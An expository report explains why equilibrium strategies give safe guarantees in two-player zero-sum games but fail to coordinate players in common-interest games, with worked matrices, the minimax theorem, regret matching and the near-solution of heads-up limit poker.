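# Why equilibrium play is safe in two-player zero-sum games and unsafe in cooperative ones

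## Games, equilibria and kinds of shared interest

Game theory is the mathematical study of how to act when each participant's result also depends on what the others do. Such situations are called *games*, and they include a hand of poker, a price war and two cars meeting on a narrow road. When two players have exactly opposed interests, each can work out a safe way to play in advance, without consulting the opponent or knowing anything about them. There is no such general method for games in which the players want the same thing.

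Chess and driving show the contrast. A perfect chess player doesn't need to know anything about the opponent. With the white pieces, such a player will get at least the result that perfect play guarantees White, whoever the opponent is. That result exists, although nobody yet knows what it is. But two faultless drivers can collide if one is from Britain, where people keep left, and the other is from France, where people keep right. If they meet head-on on an unmarked track and each keeps to the side that is correct at home, they will crash even though neither has made a mistake by the rules they learned.

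### The parts of a game

A *player* is anyone, or any program, that makes choices in the game. A *payoff* is a number for how good an outcome is for a player, with higher numbers better. When there are two players with a few options each, a *payoff matrix* holds the whole game: one player picks the row, the other picks the column, and the cell where they meet gives the first player's payoff and then the second's. For the two drivers it might look like this:

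| | Second driver keeps left | Second driver keeps right |
|---|---|---|
| First driver keeps left | 1, 1 | −10, −10 |
| First driver keeps right | −10, −10 | 1, 1 |

*Non-Cooperative Games* (Nash, 1951), the source of most of the definitions that follow, includes this matrix among six small examples but does not mention cars.

A *strategy* (machine-learning researchers usually say *policy*) is a plan for what a player does in every situation the player can observe. A chess strategy needs a move for every position. The driving game has only one decision, so "keep left" is a complete strategy. It is a *pure* strategy because it leaves nothing to chance. A *mixed* strategy assigns a probability to each pure strategy. For example, a driver might toss a fair coin and keep left on heads and right on tails. When players use mixed strategies, their payoffs are averages over the possible outcomes.

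A *best response* is a strategy that does at least as well as any other against what the other players are doing. If the second driver keeps left with probability $q$, the first driver averages $q - 10(1-q) = 11q - 10$ by keeping left and $1 - 11q$ by keeping right. These are equal at $q = 1/2$, so left is the best response when $q$ is higher and right when it is lower. The first driver therefore cannot tell which side is better without some belief about which side the second driver will choose, and the second driver is in the same position.

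A *Nash equilibrium* is a set of strategies, one per player, from which no player gains by changing strategy alone. In Nash's notation, a list of strategies $s$ is an equilibrium if, for every player $i$,

$$p_i(s) = \max_{r_i} \; p_i(s; r_i),$$

where $p_i$ is player $i$'s payoff and $(s; r_i)$ is the same list with player $i$'s strategy swapped for $r_i$. Nash proved that every game with finitely many players and pure strategies has at least one such equilibrium, provided players may mix.

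The driving game has three equilibria: both drivers keep left, both keep right, or each driver tosses a fair coin to choose a side. When both toss coins, they crash half the time and average −4.5 each. This is still an equilibrium because, against a driver who tosses a coin, keeping left and keeping right both average −4.5, so neither driver can do better by switching alone.

A player's *security level* is the highest average payoff the player can guarantee whatever the others do. A driver who always keeps left can guarantee only −10, since the other might keep right. A driver who tosses a fair coin averages −4.5 whatever the other does. If the coin is biased towards either side, a partner who always picks the opposite side will push the average below that, so −4.5 is the security level. In a two-player zero-sum game, the equilibrium strategies are exactly those that guarantee the security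 level, so neither player gives anything up by playing for the guarantee. The drivers can also guarantee their security level, but it is 5.5 points lower than the payoff each would get if they agreed on a side.

The British driver and the French one collide because each plays a part from a different equilibrium. Nash called a game solvable if replacing one player's strategy in any equilibrium with that player's strategy from any other equilibrium always produces an equilibrium. The equilibria of such a game are *interchangeable*. Every two-player zero-sum game has this property. Nash wrote "Unsolvable" beside the matrix above. Its equilibria are *incompatible*, because if one driver follows "both left" and the other follows "both right", each gets −10 instead of the 1 that either equilibrium would have given. Real drivers avoid this with a *convention*, an arbitrary but shared way of choosing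 among equilibria. The two who collided were following different conventions.

### From opposed interests to identical ones

How much the players' interests overlap can vary while the choices stay the same. Keep the road and the two options, and change only what the drivers care about:

| | Both keep left | Both keep right | Different sides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-sum | 1, −1 | 1, −1 | −10, 10 |
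| Mixed-motive | 2, 1 | 1, 2 | −10, −10 |
| Common-interest | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | −10, −10 |

In the zero-sum row, the second driver is trying to ram the first. In a *zero-sum game*, the payoffs always add up to zero, so with two players one's gain is the other's loss. (Chess scores add up to one if a win is worth one point and a draw half a point, but subtracting half a point from each player's score makes the total zero without changing either player's preferences.) In the mixed-motive row, both drivers want to avoid a crash, but the first has a British car and would rather keep left, while the second has a French car and would rather keep right. In a *mixed-motive game*, the players' interests partly agree and partly conflict. The last row is the original matrix. In a *common-interest game*, each outcome gives all players equal payoffs.

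Authors differ in how strictly they define a "common-interest" game. Some require only that one outcome be every player's favourite, even if the players disagree about all the rest. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) uses a stricter definition, in which whenever one player's payoff goes up, the others' must go up too, though perhaps by different amounts. From here on, this report uses the strictest definition, in which all players' payoffs are identical. It does so because identical payoffs remove every motive to cheat, bluff or hold out for a better deal, so if two such players still do badly, a conflict of interest cannot be the explanation.

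Identical interests are also different from symmetric ones. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), a survey of how systems of several AI programs can fail, gives the example of two agents who want the same prize when only one can have it. Their interests are symmetric, but they are rivals. If they could only win the prize as a team, their interests would be identical. The survey concedes that this is rare among people, since even teammates may each want to score the winning point. It is much easier to give two programs exactly the same goal. The idealisation can also be useful when interests are nearly identical. Two self-driving cars on one road might compete a little over who gets ahead, but a collision would harm both far more than getting ahead would benefit either.

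In this report, a cooperative game is one in which the players stand to gain by working together, whether or not anyone can enforce a deal. Nash used the term differently. He called a game cooperative if the players can make deals that an umpire will enforce, and non-cooperative if they act independently, without communicating or forming coalitions. By his definition, the two drivers are playing a non-cooperative game, even though they want exactly the same thing.

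The restriction to two players matters because, with three, two players can gain together at the expense of the third even when the payoffs add up to zero in every outcome. Dafoe and colleagues therefore observe that pure conflict hardly exists outside two-player games, since with a third player some pair will usually have something to cooperate about.

Pure conflict is uncommon even among two-player games. Dafoe and colleagues point to the simplest family, in which two players have two pure strategies each and only the order in which each player ranks the four outcomes matters. A taxonomy by Robinson and Goforth counts 144 such games, and the overwhelming majority contain some common interest. If no player is indifferent between two outcomes, each player can rank the four outcomes in 24 ways, which gives 576 pairs of rankings. Swapping the rows or the columns of a matrix only relabels the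 game, so each game appears four times among these pairs, and a quarter of 576 is 144. For any ranking the first player has, only one of the second player's 24 is its exact reverse, so 6 of the 144 games are pure conflict. In another 6 the two players agree completely, and the other 132 mix conflict with common interest.

This count makes it hard to treat the zero-sum case as typical and the driving game as a curiosity. It is only limited evidence about real situations, though, because a list of possible matrices is not a sample of the situations people actually get into, and the 144 may not come up equally often. Dafoe and colleagues think pure conflict is rare in the real world too, but they present this only as a belief. The list also leaves out games with ties, which excludes the driving game itself, since neither driver minds which side they share.

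### How the question arose, and how it came back

The mathematician John von Neumann proved the minimax theorem in *Zur Theorie der Gesellschaftsspiele* (1928). Under this theorem, each side in a finite two-player zero-sum game can secure a fixed average payoff with a suitable mixed strategy. Most accounts date modern game theory from that paper, according to *A Beautiful Math* (2006), a book for general readers. Von Neumann's later theory of games with many players, which he built with the economist Oskar Morgenstern, rested on the coalitions that players might form. Nash dropped the coalitions and kept the idea of strategies that are best against each other. His definition gives the same solutions as von Neumann's in two-player zero-sum games and also applies to every other finite game, but it does not extend von Neumann's payoff guarantee to those other games.

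*Games and Decisions*, a 1957 textbook by R. Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa, describes the loss in detail. In a two-player zero-sum game, a player never gains by announcing a strategy beforehand, and the two players never gain by talking things over. Strategies from different equilibria can be combined to form another equilibrium, and each player gets the same payoff in all of them. The strategies with the best guarantees are exactly the equilibrium strategies. Luce and Raiffa showed that all of these properties fail for a couple who would rather spend the evening together than apart but disagree about whether to see a prize fight or a ballet. This game has the same structure as the mixed-motive drivers in the table above. Of players in perfect agreement, they remarked only that the analysis is trivial. Choosing which outcome to aim for is trivial, but Nash's matrix had already shown that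 reaching it is not when each player must carry out half of it without communicating.

For a long time, researchers working on game-playing programs had little reason to worry about this. Their famous successes were in backgammon, chess, Go, StarCraft and two-player poker, all contests between two sides. Dafoe and colleagues suggest that researchers were drawn to such games because they are tractable. In a two-player zero-sum game, the strategy with the best guarantee is also an equilibrium strategy, linear programming finds it efficiently once the matrix is written down, and it doesn't matter which equilibrium is found. Dafoe and colleagues also looked at citations, sorting papers by keywords such as "chess" and "social dilemma". They included papers from machine learning and from reinforcement learning, the branch in which programs learn by trial and error from a reward. Of the multi-agent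 work these papers cited, around 10 to 15% concerned pure conflict, compared with 2% for economics and 4% for other multi-agent research. They acknowledge that keywords are a rough measure, but the gap is wide.

*The Hanabi Challenge* (Bard, Foerster and colleagues, 2019) proposed Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which each player can see everyone's cards except their own, as a test for programs that play as a team. It chose Hanabi partly because the value of a program's strategy there depends critically on its teammates' strategies, whereas any equilibrium in a two-player zero-sum game gives a program a meaningful worst-case guarantee. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* makes the same point with the example of choosing which side of the road to drive on. It adds that games of common interest and of mixed motives often have a vast number of mutually incompatible solutions, and that the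 problem is worse when players cannot see everything.

A game has *partial observability* when each player sees only part of its state. Chess players see the whole board, but poker players see their own cards and not their opponents', while Hanabi players see their teammates' cards and not their own.

*Self-play* means training or testing an agent with copies of itself, or with the partners it trained with. *Cross-play* means testing it with partners from separate training runs. The driving game shows why cross-play is useful. If every self-play training run ends with both drivers on the same side, but luck determines which side, then every run scores a perfect 1 in self-play. When drivers from different runs are paired, though, half the pairs will crash, and the average score will be −4.5, the same as if the drivers had chosen sides by tossing coins.

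## A two-player zero-sum game worked through

Two players, Row and Column, choose at the same time. The table below shows only Row's payoffs. Because the game is zero-sum, Column's payoff is the negative of Row's, so Column wants Row's payoff to be as low as possible.

| | Column plays left | Column plays right |
|---|---|---|
| Row plays top | 3 | −1 |
| Row plays bottom | −2 | 1 |

Neither player has a satisfactory pure strategy. Row could lose 1 by playing top and 2 by playing bottom, so the best payoff Row can guarantee without mixing is −1. Column could lose 3 by playing left and 1 by playing right, so Column can guarantee losing no more than 1. Trying to outguess the other player doesn't close the gap between −1 and 1. If Row expects right, Row should play bottom, but a Column who foresees this will play left. Row does better with top against left, and Column does better with right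 against top, so the reasoning returns to where it started.

### Solving for the two mixes

Suppose Row plays top with probability $p$. Row then averages $3p - 2(1-p) = 5p - 2$ against left and $-p + (1-p) = 1 - 2p$ against right. As $p$ grows, Row does better against left and worse against right. Row's worst case is the lower of the two averages, and it is highest where they are equal, at $p = 3/7$. With that mix, Row averages

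$$\tfrac{3}{7}(3) + \tfrac{4}{7}(-2) = \tfrac{1}{7} \ \text{ against left}, \qquad \tfrac{3}{7}(-1) + \tfrac{4}{7}(1) = \tfrac{1}{7} \ \text{ against right}.$$

If Column mixes left and right, Row's average is a blend of 1/7 and 1/7, so it is still 1/7.

Column can do the same calculation. If Column plays left with probability $q$, Row averages $4q - 1$ by playing top and $1 - 3q$ by playing bottom. These are equal at $q = 2/7$, where both are again 1/7. So Row can secure an average of at least 1/7, and Column can hold Row to at most 1/7. This number is the *value* of the game. The two mixes also form a Nash equilibrium, since against either one the other player gets the same average from both options and cannot gain by switching.

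The guarantee holds only on average. When both players use these mixes, in 49 rounds Row will on average gain 3 points in each of 6 rounds and 1 point in each of 20, and lose 1 point in each of 15 and 2 points in each of 8. Row therefore loses 23 of the 49 rounds despite playing an optimal strategy, but finishes 7 points ahead overall.

Even a rough mix can achieve much of this. In *Foundations of Non-Cooperative Games*, Holzman solves a similar game where Row's payoffs are 8 and 3 in the top row and 1 and 5 in the bottom row. Row's best pure guarantee is 3. Tossing a fair coin raises it to 4, and the best mix, which plays top 4/9 of the time, raises it only to 37/9, or about 4.11. For a larger matrix, linear programming can find the largest number $v$ for which some mix averages at least $v$ against every column. Poker and Go are so large, however, that programs for them reach only approximate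 equilibria.

### The minimax theorem and the guarantee

Write $x$ for any mixed strategy of Row's, $y$ for any mixed strategy of Column's, and $u(x, y)$ for Row's average payoff when they meet. For every finite two-player zero-sum game, von Neumann's minimax theorem gives

$$\max_x \min_y \, u(x,y) \;=\; \min_y \max_x \, u(x,y) \;=\; v.$$

On the left, Row chooses a mix first and Column then picks whatever is worst for Row. In the middle, Column chooses first and Row then picks whatever is best for Row. Choosing second can't hurt, so the left side is never larger than the middle, and with pure strategies it may well be smaller (−1 against 1 in the game above). The theorem shows that the two are equal once the players can mix, so it makes no difference which of them has to reveal a strategy first.

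That was not obvious in advance. According to Holzman, the mathematician Émile Borel was probably the first to realise what mixing could do, but Borel suspected that some games might have no value even with mixed strategies, as the survey *Zero-Sum Two-Person Games* recounts.

Nash (1950), in *Equilibrium Points in n-Person Games*, remarked that for two-player zero-sum games the minimax theorem is equivalent to the existence of an equilibrium. The step from an equilibrium to the theorem is short, and the guarantee comes out on the way. Let $(x^*, y^*)$ be an equilibrium. Column has nothing to gain by leaving $y^*$, and Column gains exactly when Row loses, so

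$$u(x^*, y) \ge u(x^*, y^*) \quad \text{for every } y.$$

If Column could lower Row's payoff by departing from $y^*$, that departure would raise Column's own payoff, and $y^*$ would not be a best response to $x^*$. So by playing $x^*$, Row guarantees at least the equilibrium payoff, whatever Column does.

Row can't gain by leaving $x^*$ either, so $u(x, y^*) \le u(x^*, y^*)$ for every $x$. Since Column might play $y^*$, no strategy can guarantee Row more than $u(x^*, y^*)$. Playing $x^*$ does guarantee that much, so $u(x^*, y^*)$ is Row's security level. By the same two inequalities, Column can hold Row to $u(x^*, y^*)$ and no lower. Both sides of the theorem's equation therefore equal $u(x^*, y^*)$. Nash proved that every finite game has an equilibrium, so the theorem follows.

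Conversely, Rubinstein (2005), in the lecture notes *Zero Sum Games*, proves that if the game has a value, any strategy that guarantees Row's security level forms an equilibrium with any strategy that guarantees Column's. The players can therefore each choose a strategy with the best worst-case payoff, without coordinating, and still arrive at an equilibrium.

### Why it doesn't matter which equilibrium a player picks

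Some zero-sum games have many equilibria, so Row might prepare for one and Column for another. Suppose $(x, y)$ and $(x', y')$ are both equilibria. Then

$$u(x,y) \;\ge\; u(x',y) \;\ge\; u(x',y') \;\ge\; u(x,y') \;\ge\; u(x,y).$$

Each step holds because one of the players has no reason to switch:

| Step | Whose motive justifies it |
|---|---|
| $u(x,y) \ge u(x',y)$ | Row's: in the equilibrium $(x,y)$, Row can't gain by switching from $x$ to $x'$ |
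| $u(x',y) \ge u(x',y')$ | Column's: in the equilibrium $(x',y')$, Column can't lower Row's payoff by switching from $y'$ to $y$ |
| $u(x',y') \ge u(x,y')$ | Row's: in the equilibrium $(x',y')$, Row can't gain by switching from $x'$ to $x$ |
| $u(x,y') \ge u(x,y)$ | Column's: in the equilibrium $(x,y)$, Column can't lower Row's payoff by switching from $y$ to $y'$ |

The chain starts and ends with the same number and never rises, so all four payoffs are equal. Every equilibrium therefore has the same value, and so do the pairs formed by swapping strategies between equilibria, $(x', y)$ and $(x, y')$.

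It remains to show that $(x', y)$ and $(x, y')$ are also equilibria. We start with $(x', y)$. Against $y$, Row cannot get more than $u(x, y)$, because $(x, y)$ is an equilibrium, and $x'$ already gets that much. Against $x'$, Column cannot push Row below $u(x', y')$, because $(x', y')$ is an equilibrium, and $y$ already holds Row to that. Neither player can gain by switching, so $(x', y)$ is an equilibrium. The same argument works for $(x, y')$. This is the interchangeability that Nash required of a solvable game.

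The proof breaks down for the two drivers in a place that is easy to find. Row's two steps hold in any game. Column's two steps rely on Column wanting Row's payoff to be low. When both players receive the same payoff, Column wants it to be high, and those two inequalities turn round. If $x$ and $y$ are "keep left" and $x'$ and $y'$ are "keep right", the chain becomes

$$1 \;\ge\; -10 \;\le\; 1 \;\ge\; -10 \;\le\; 1.$$

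Every step is still true, but the payoffs can now fall and rise again, so they need not be equal. The two pairs that mix strategies from different equilibria are the crashes. Column's steps also require that there be only two players, since Column might gain at a third player's expense while Row's payoff rose or fell.

A slightly bigger zero-sum game shows the interchangeability at work:

| | Left | Middle | Right |
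|---|---|---|---|
| Top | **2** | 3 | **2** |
| Centre | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Bottom | **2** | 4 | **2** |

The four numbers in bold are *saddle points*. Each is the lowest number in its row, so Column can't lower it by switching columns, and the highest in its column, so Row can't raise it by switching rows. A saddle point is therefore an equilibrium in pure strategies. The players don't need to agree on which one to play. If Row plays top, aiming for the top left saddle point, and Column plays right, aiming for the bottom right one, they land on the top right cell, which is also a saddle point and also pays Row 2. Even if Row tosses a coin between top and bottom and Column tosses one between left and right, Row still gets 2 every time.

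In *Saddle points*, LaValle (2020) gives the same reason why having several saddle points doesn't create a coordination problem. He also says that a game with more than one saddle point must have at least four. That is true if two of them are in different rows and different columns, but a matrix with 2 and 2 in its top row and 1 and 1 in its bottom row has only two.

The same matrix shows how an opponent's mistake can help Row. If Column plays middle, Row gets 3 from top or 4 from bottom instead of 2, without having to notice the mistake or change strategy to punish it. Row's choice between equilibrium strategies can therefore affect how much Row gains from a mistake, but not Row's guaranteed payoff.

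### What it means to ignore the opponent

A player who follows an equilibrium strategy in a zero-sum game still responds to the opponent's moves, because in most games a strategy has to cover whatever the opponent has just done. Suppose the rules of the first game changed so that Row saw Column's choice before moving. Row's best strategy would be "top after left, bottom after right", which earns 3 after left and 1 after right. Column would choose right, and the value would rise from 1/7 to 1. Row's move now depends entirely on Column's, but Row can still write the strategy down before the game without knowing who Column is or what Column is likely to do.

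Chess works the same way, except that the plan is far too long to write out. Holzman describes the procedure that would produce it, which game theorists call *backward induction*. The procedure starts from the positions where the game is over and labels each one a win for White, a win for Black or a draw. It then labels the positions from which every move ends the game, and continues backwards to the opening. On the opponent's turn, it uses the move that is worst for the player, regardless of which move this particular opponent would choose.

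To find a best response in the first game, Row has to estimate $q$, the probability that Column plays left, because top is better when $q$ is above 2/7 and bottom is better when it is below. To find the mix that secures 1/7, Row needs only the four numbers in the table. In Holzman's words, Row gets the guarantee "without making any assumptions about his opponent's behavior". Row's average cannot fall below 1/7 whether Column plays expertly, badly or at random, even if Column knows that Row plays top with probability 3/7. The same reasoning applies when the players hold hidden information, because a strategy then specifies what to do for each thing the player might see.

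Row does have to know the rules. If the payoffs in the table are wrong, or if Column has a third option that Row has overlooked, the calculated guarantee applies to a different game from the one being played. Row must also keep each random choice secret until Column has moved. Column can know the odds without hurting Row, but if Column could see which row Row had picked, Column would answer top with right and bottom with left. Row's mix would then average −11/7, which is worse than playing top every time.

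Row can also ignore Column's promises and threats. If Column announces, "I always play left," Row could believe it and play top to win 3, but if Column is lying and plays right, Column wins 1. Row can play the 3/7 mix without deciding whether the announcement is true. Halpern, Heller and Winter (2023), in *The Benefits of Coarse Preferences*, make a similar argument about a subtler kind of commitment, where a player commits to treating some different payoffs as equal. They argue that in a zero-sum game, a player would make such a commitment only to gain by it, and any gain is the opponent's loss, so the opponent should act as if the commitment had never been made. They prove that when players choose these commitments to serve their real payoffs, the outcome is still the minimax value.

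Halpern and colleagues also regard commitment as superfluous in common-interest games, because the players "can easily coordinate" on the best outcome. That is a strong assumption. The two drivers want the same outcome and have no reason to lie, so if one announced "I'm keeping left" and the other believed it, each would gain 5.5 points over tossing coins. In the zero-sum game, the listener gains nothing from an announcement because they can secure the game's value without it.

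### What the guarantee costs

In rock-paper-scissors, with 1 for a win, 0 for a tie and −1 for a loss, the equilibrium strategy is to play each shape a third of the time. Against an opponent who always plays rock, a player using this strategy wins a third of the time, ties a third and loses a third, for an average of 0 points per round. A player who noticed the opponent's habit and always played paper would win every round, for an average of 1 point.

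The opponent plays terribly here, yet the equilibrium strategy gains nothing from it. Against a player who mixes evenly, rock does as well as paper or scissors. The opponent's error is playing rock too often, and only a player who responds to that frequency can profit from it. Column's error in the three-by-three game was different, because middle is a bad choice against Row's equilibrium strategies, and choosing it immediately lowers Column's payoff. Similarly, if the always-rock player sometimes forgot to show a hand and forfeited the round, the equilibrium player would win those rounds.

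As in rock-paper-scissors, Row's equilibrium mix in the first game of this section earns the same against every opponent. It earns 1/7 even against a Column who always plays left, when top would earn 3. Against a Column who tosses a fair coin, top would average 1, seven times the value of the game.

To collect these gains Row has to leave the safe mix, and doing so exposes Row to a loss. The size of that exposure is a strategy's *exploitability*, meaning how far its worst-case payoff falls below the value of the game:

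| Row's probability of playing top | Average against left | Average against right | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3/7 | 1/7 | 1/7 | 0 |
| 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/7 |
| 1 | 3 | −1 | 8/7 |

Row can benefit from playing top without being certain what Column will do. Top earns Row 20/7 more than the safe mix when Column plays left and 8/7 less when Column plays right, so it does better on average if Column plays left more than 2/7 of the time. But Column may have played left earlier to lure Row into playing top. If Column plays left for ten rounds and then plays right for as long as Row keeps playing top, Column can recover the early losses, provided the game lasts long enough and Row is slow to react.

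In a zero-sum game, a model of the opponent is useful for winning as much as possible from weak opponents, but it is optional. A player with no model, or a bad one, can play the equilibrium strategy and guarantee at least the value of the game on average. That value depends on the game. In a symmetric game such as rock-paper-scissors it is 0, so equilibrium play guarantees only that the player will not lose on average.

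### Value and equilibrium are different ideas

Sorin (2022), in *Value and Equilibrium*, argues that value and equilibrium are complementary ideas and that neither reduces to the other, even though the same strategies secure the value and form the equilibria in a two-player zero-sum game. A value is what one player can guarantee whatever the other does, while an equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, from which no player gains by deviating alone. Nash, by contrast, presented his equilibrium as a generalisation of the zero-sum solution.

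One of his formulations shows that Row can secure the value alone, with no assumption about what Column wants. For any number $a$, if Row has a reply to each of Column's strategies that earns at least $a$, then Row also has a single strategy that earns at least $a$ against all of them. In the game above, this works for any $a$ up to 1/7. Row can therefore use one mix without knowing Column's strategy $y$, instead of choosing a different reply for each $y$.

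Sorin also gives a small game, due to Robert Aumann and Michael Maschler, in which the two ideas come apart. Row's payoff is on the left in each cell:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Top | 2, 0 | 0, 1 |
| Bottom | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |

The players' interests are still nearly opposed, since Column wins 1 in exactly the cells where Row gets nothing. But the game is not zero-sum, because Row values one of its two winning cells twice as much as the other, while Column loses equally in both.

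In the only equilibrium, Row plays top half the time and Column plays left a third of the time. Row averages 2/3 and Column averages 1/2. These averages equal the players' security levels, but Row's equilibrium strategy does not guarantee the 2/3. If Column switches to always playing right, Row's average drops to 1/2, while Column still averages 1/2. To guarantee 2/3, Row must play top a third of the time, which averages 2/3 whether Column plays left or right. Against Column's equilibrium mix, this strategy earns as much as Row's equilibrium strategy does. Sorin sees no strong argument for playing the equilibrium strategy if the players meet only once.

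Row's equilibrium mix and safe mix can differ because they depend on different players' payoffs. The equilibrium mix must make Column indifferent between left and right, so it depends on Column's payoffs. The safe mix must give Row the same payoff against left and right, so it depends on Row's payoffs. In a zero-sum game, Column's payoffs are Row's with the signs reversed, so both calculations give the same mix.

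Value and equilibrium can also agree outside zero-sum games. In the prisoner's dilemma, two suspects each choose whether to deny a crime or confess. With Holzman's payoffs, both get 2 if both deny and 1 if both confess, and if only one confesses, that suspect gets 3 and the other gets 0. Confessing is the only equilibrium strategy, and it also guarantees the security level of 1. The same holds in every prisoner's dilemma, because confessing is better for a suspect whatever the other does, and the worst that can then happen is that the other confesses too, which is the equilibrium outcome. Both suspects would still prefer the 2 they would each get if both denied.

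In the prisoner's dilemma, value and equilibrium agree because one choice is best against everything the other player might do. When the players' interests are fully opposed, the two agree even without such a choice, as the proof above shows. It also matters little whether the payoffs add up to zero. If two players rank all outcomes in exactly opposite orders, including the outcomes of mixed strategies, then rescaling their payoffs turns the game into a zero-sum one. Game theorists had long assumed something like this, and *Two-Person Adversarial Games are Zero-Sum* (2024) proves it in a very general form.

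The minimax theorem also applies to the drivers, because it concerns a single table of numbers. For the first driver's payoffs alone, it gives −4.5, the security level that a driver reaches by tossing a coin. To hold the first driver to −4.5, the second would have to toss a coin as well, and would also average −4.5. Unlike Column in the zero-sum game, the second driver has no reason to hold the other player to the value. Holzman therefore rejects worst-case reasoning for two drivers choosing a side of the road, because neither has cause to expect the worst from someone whose interests are identical to their own.

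## Two-player poker and Go programs

Poker and Go are far too large to solve by hand, so programs learn them largely through self-play. This should work in a two-player zero-sum game because, if both copies of a program keep their *regret* low as they learn, their average strategies approach an equilibrium, and an equilibrium strategy guarantees the value of the game.

### How low regret leads to an equilibrium

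A player's regret for an option is the total the player would have earned by choosing it in every round so far, against the moves the opponent actually made, minus the total the player did earn. The player's overall regret is the regret for the option that would have earned the most.

*Regret matching* is a simple rule for keeping regret low. In each round, the player chooses each option with a probability proportional to its regret, treating negative regrets as zero. If no option has a positive regret, the player picks at random.

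Take matching pennies, in which Row and Column each show heads or tails. Row wins 1 from Column if the coins match, and Column wins 1 from Row if they differ. The value is 0, and in the only equilibrium both players choose by tossing a fair coin. The first three rounds of regret matching might go like this:

| Round | Row's strategy | Column's strategy | Row, Column show | Row's regrets afterwards | Column's regrets afterwards |
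|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Toss a coin | Toss a coin | Heads, heads | Heads 0, tails −2 | Heads 0, tails 2 |
| 2 | Toss a coin | Tails | Tails, tails | Heads −2, tails −2 | Heads 2, tails 2 |
| 3 | Toss a coin | Toss a coin | Heads, tails | Heads −2, tails 0 | Heads 0, tails 2 |

In round 1 Column loses 1 and would have won 1 with tails, so Column's regret for tails is 2. Column therefore shows tails in round 2, but Row's coin also lands on tails and Column loses again. Column now regrets both options equally, so Column tosses a coin in round 3. In round 4 Column will go back to tails. The strategies can keep swinging for a long time, but their average over all the rounds converges.

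So far Row has shown heads 2/3 of the time and Column 1/3 of the time. An opponent who knew these frequencies could win an average of 1/3 per round from either player, so each average strategy has an exploitability of 1/3. Row's average regret per round is 0 and Column's is 2/3. The two exploitabilities add up to 2/3, as do the two average regrets, and these sums are always equal.

To see why, let $\bar x$ and $\bar y$ be the two players' average strategies, $\bar u$ Row's average payoff and $v$ the value of the game. The average regrets are

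$$r_{\text{Row}} = \max_x u(x, \bar y) - \bar u, \qquad r_{\text{Column}} = \bar u - \min_y u(\bar x, y).$$

Column's regret has this form because Column gains whatever Row loses. When we add the two, $\bar u$ cancels:

$$r_{\text{Row}} + r_{\text{Column}} = \big[\max_x u(x, \bar y) - v\big] + \big[v - \min_y u(\bar x, y)\big].$$

The first bracket is the exploitability of Column's average strategy and the second is the exploitability of Row's. Neither can be negative, so if both average regrets shrink to zero, both exploitabilities do too.

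Regret matching makes the average regrets shrink. Suppose Row's regrets for heads and tails are $A$ and $B$, both positive, and heads would earn $d$ more than tails against Column's next move. Row shows tails with probability $B/(A+B)$, so the regret for heads rises by $dB/(A+B)$ on average, while the regret for tails falls by $dA/(A+B)$. These changes cancel when weighted by $A$ and $B$, so each round adds, on average, only the squares of that round's changes to $A^2 + B^2$. Those squares are bounded, so the regrets grow no faster than the square root of the number of rounds. With $a$ options and payoffs that differ by at most $L$, the expected total regret after $T$ rounds is at most $L\sqrt{aT}$, whatever the opponent does. In matching pennies, the expected average regret is therefore at most about 0.028 after 10,000 rounds.

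The two drivers from the first section could also learn by regret matching, and their average regrets would shrink to zero. But they receive the same payoff, so $\bar u$ has the same sign in both regrets and no longer cancels when the regrets are added. A pair can settle on either side of the road with zero regret, so low regret does not prevent crashes between drivers from different pairs.

A program has to stop learning at some point, so in practice it reaches only an approximate equilibrium. Suppose neither player can gain more than $\varepsilon$ by leaving the pair $(x, y)$. Row's best reply to $y$ earns at least $v$, and that is at most $\varepsilon$ more than $x$ earns, so $u(x, y) \ge v - \varepsilon$. Column can lower Row's payoff by at most another $\varepsilon$ by switching from $y$ to some $y'$. So for every $y'$,

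$$u(x, y') \;\ge\; u(x, y) - \varepsilon \;\ge\; v - 2\varepsilon.$$

Row's shortfall can be as large as $2\varepsilon$, so a small error in the equilibrium lowers Row's guarantee only slightly. For example, if the top row of a matrix gives Row $-\varepsilon$ and $-2\varepsilon$ and the bottom row gives 0 and 0, the value is 0. Neither player can gain more than $\varepsilon$ by leaving the top left cell, but always playing top guarantees Row only $-2\varepsilon$.

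### Poker: a guarantee nearly attained

Bowling, Burch and colleagues (2015), in *Heads-up Limit Hold'em Poker is Solved*, computed a strategy very close to an equilibrium for a game that people play for money. Heads-up limit Texas hold'em is two-player poker with fixed bet sizes and a limited number of raises. Each player holds two cards that the other cannot see. The game has about $3 \times 10^{14}$ decision points, counting situations that look the same to the player as one.

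This game is too large to write down as a matrix. Even a toy version of poker with six cards and 288 decision points has more than $10^{86}$ pure strategies. *Counterfactual regret minimisation* avoids the problem by keeping a regret for each action at each decision point, instead of one for each complete strategy. These local regrets bound the regret for any complete strategy, so the algorithm only has to reduce each local regret.

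Bowling and colleagues used the variant CFR+, which resets negative regrets to zero so that an action that once looked bad can be played again as soon as it proves useful. They ran it for 68.5 days on a cluster of 200 computers, making 1,579 passes through the game. They kept the players' latest strategies instead of the averages, because in their experience the latest ones also converged. The theorem about averages doesn't cover the latest strategies, but they didn't need it because they could calculate the finished strategy's exploitability directly.

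An opponent who always made the best possible reply would beat the program by an average of 0.986 thousandths of a big blind per hand, where the big blind is the unit of stakes. To judge whether that was small enough, Bowling and colleagues imagined such an opponent playing 200 hands an hour, 12 hours a day, for 70 years, or about 61 million hands. Luck moves the result of a single hand by about 5 big blinds (one standard deviation), so after a lifetime of play the average per hand would still be uncertain by about 0.64 thousandths of a big blind. The opponent would have about a 1 in 20 chance of finishing behind. Bowling and colleagues therefore called the game "essentially weakly solved", where a weak solution is a strategy that secures the game's value from the start of play.

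A player who secures the value of the game can still lose on average when the opponent deals. If both play perfectly, the dealer wins an average of between 87.7 and 89.7 thousandths of a big blind per hand from the other player. The players take turns dealing, so the advantage evens out.

The resulting program, Cepheus, went online, where anyone could inspect its strategy and play against it. Among visitors who had played at least 500 hands, even the strongest fifth lost an average of 87 thousandths of a big blind per hand. Unlike the player who always chose rock, they made errors that lose on average against an equilibrium strategy.

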